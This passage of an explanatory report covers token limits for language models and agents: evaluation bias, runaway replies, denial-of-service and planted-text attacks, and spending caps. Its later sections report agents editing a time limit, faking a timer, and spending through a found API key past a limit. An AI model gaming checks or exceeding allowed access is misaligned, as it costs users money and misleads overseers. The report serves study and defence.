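The lower figure describes solutions that finish, and the higher one describes a system whose users get nothing from an unfinished solution. The researchers treat the dropped solutions as if they would never have ended. But in a test with three times the token budget, only 37% of those problems still ran out of tokens, so most seem to have just needed a larger budget.

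Dropping replies also affects models unequally. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of text formatting, excluded 12% to 13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies and none of GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Gemini's replies were two to three times as long, and some got stuck repeating a single character. Gemini's score therefore leaves out some of its worst replies.

The most serious distortion for safety is in tests for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents cybersecurity tasks with a limit on the total tokens per task. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. With a limit of one million, all of these tasks would have appeared to be beyond the agents' ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the company Irregular, concludes that evaluators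 need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

The size of the error varies with the model and the task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for last year's models may be too small for this year's. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. The institute found that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

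### Runaway generation

Very few replies reach a high cap, but those few can take up much of a server's time. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, collected 15,000 replies to maths problems from each of three models, with a cap of 65,536 tokens per reply. Only 31 of the 45,000 replies reached the cap, and 25 of those ended in an exactly repeating loop.

Llama 3.3 70B finished its first 14,989 requests in 31 minutes. The last 11 took almost 40 more minutes, or 53.9% of the total run time. Its typical reply had 463 tokens, so one reply that reached the cap used as many output tokens as about 140 typical ones. Chen had to abandon a fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, which finished 4,354 replies in 12 minutes but then slowed to about 1.2 a minute. After three hours, most of its 15,000 requests were still unfinished.

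Chen also calculated that a cap half as high would have cut off none of Llama's correct answers and only seven of the 28,833 correct answers from the other two models. In this test, the lower cap would have limited the damage from runaway replies with almost no loss of accuracy.

Attackers can also provoke long replies, though nobody was attacking Chen's server. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) examines inputs that delay or prevent the end token. Such attacks slow a service and in extreme cases make it unavailable to other users. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also covers attacks that tamper with a model's training or weights.

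The person who pays for the unwanted output may not have sent the harmful text. *Chatter Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker might plant the text in a document or code repository that a user then asks a model about.

OWASP, a group that publishes software security guidance, includes this problem in its list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models, under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The entry covers any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. It includes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up a bill instead of crashing a server.

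The risk rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth in the 2026 edition, which combines a vote by practitioners with data on recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new entry emphasises that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Because a single request can be expensive, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, and the entry also recommends spending caps and automatic cut-outs for agents.

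At $10 per million output tokens, a cap of 128,000 tokens limits a single reply to $1.28, but an agent can still run up a large bill over thousands of requests.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes such a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial firm's agent was reconciling accounts when it reached a corrupted entry and its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the entry, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. This cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

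*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 budget overruns by agents between 2023 and 2026, across 21 software projects. The catalogue shows that the problem recurs in independently built software, but it can't show how common the problem is, because it includes only cases in which something went wrong.

Spending limits don't always prevent overspending. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spend alerts only notify the customer, while a separate hard-limit setting makes requests fail once recorded spending reaches the limit. Microsoft argues that even a monthly cap acts too late, because the run that overspent may have finished before it takes effect.

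In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) tested a limit of one cent per run. The software acted only after spending had crossed the limit, and it stopped two runs at estimated costs of 40 and 48 cents. Software can avoid this by reserving the highest possible cost of each request before sending it, calculated from the number of tokens in the prompt and the output cap. If 10 cents are left and the next request could cost 12, the software refuses to send it.

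### Agents that know about a limit

An overrun is evidence of disobedience only if the agent had been told about the limit and could detect that it was exceeding it. In Churchill's account, nobody had told the accounting agent when to stop trying, so the fault was in how the firm had set it up.

Other agents can check their limits but misjudge how much they can do within them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents ran research projects and could check their remaining tokens, outside computing and time at any moment. Both spent less than half of their API budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers think the agents misjudged how much they could do in a few hours. Misjudgement can also lead to overruns, as when the models in BAGEN underestimated how much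 more budget they would need.

A few agents have changed a limit or the way software measured it. In an early case from 2024, The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research, ran experiments that took too long. It edited the code to extend its own time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

*When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a later experiment for a university course, tested agents on writing code that had to sort a list within a time limit. The agents could edit every file in the workspace, including the tests. At its eighteenth step, one agent replaced the timer with a version that reported times faster than the real ones. It wrote, "It's deceptive, but the prompt encourages creativity." This is good evidence that the agent understood the limit and chose to evade it. But the limit applied to the program, not to the agent's own work, and the agent took its prompt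 as permission.

A less clear case, from July 2026, involves a spending limit. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer had split a large image and video job between ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developer reports that one session used up its subscription allowance, then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid API with a key from a file in the working folder. In one day the scripts made 1,917 requests and cost about $453. The developer's bill for the month was $812, even though they had set a spend limit of $600.

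The agent had instructions to keep working until the job was complete. They ruled out the ChatGPT website but did not mention the paid interface, so it broke no explicit rule. One person replying in the thread blamed a gap in governance, because the agent had treated access to a key as permission to spend money.

It is also unclear whether the agent turned to the paid interface because it had reached the usage limit. The developer cites the first script at the start of a 4,439-line transcript and the message about the limit at the end.

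Improvado, a software company, describes a similar loss of $1,768 in one night. Its agent could read a working key in a local file, the key had no spending cap, and the only restriction was in the prompt. Here the agent does seem to have disregarded an instruction. Improvado concludes that a company shouldn't rely on an agent to obey a restriction when the agent is unreliable at everything else.

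Developers can separate these explanations by repeating a task with the limit and an exact running count in the prompt. If the overrun disappears, the agent probably lacked the information. If the agent keeps going anyway, as Ramp Labs' coding agents did, it may be giving more weight to finishing the task. Evading a limit takes a further step, such as editing a timer or switching to another key, which should appear in the records, though not necessarily in the agent's own log. Codex's request log showed no paid calls because separate scripts had made them, and the developer found the charges on the billing page.

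### What an outside cap can and can't fix

Churchill treats overruns as an ordinary engineering problem and says the accounting agent lacked a ceiling that halts the work. This view is right about cost, because a hard limit in software works the same way whether an agent was never told of it, miscounted, or is trying to evade it. But the limit works only if the agent can't change or bypass it. In the Codex case, the subscription limit did not cover the key in the same folder.

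A ceiling can stop an agent at a dangerous moment. Suppose an accounting agent moves $500 by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another. If the ceiling stops the agent between the two steps, $500 is missing from the books. Databases normally prevent this by applying either both changes or neither. A spending cap doesn't solve the problem. The developer has to make each kind of action safe to interrupt, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

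Limits can control a program's costs but also cause it to lose finished work. Vu (2026), in *Retrying LLM calls only when unbilled, and salvaging cut-off replies*, describes a small news service whose program asks a model twice a day for short briefs on the main stories. Each run makes at most two requests and can use at most half of the day's token budget, which caps the cost. But one reply reached its output cap in the middle of the JSON, and that single error made the program discard every brief the model had already finished, with the next run 11 to 13 hours away.

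Vu's program now keeps every complete entry before the cut, which is safe because each brief makes sense without the others. But the pharmacy leaflet's first sentence is dangerous without the second, so software should reject the whole leaflet and ask for it again, with a higher cap or a length limit that the model can plan for.
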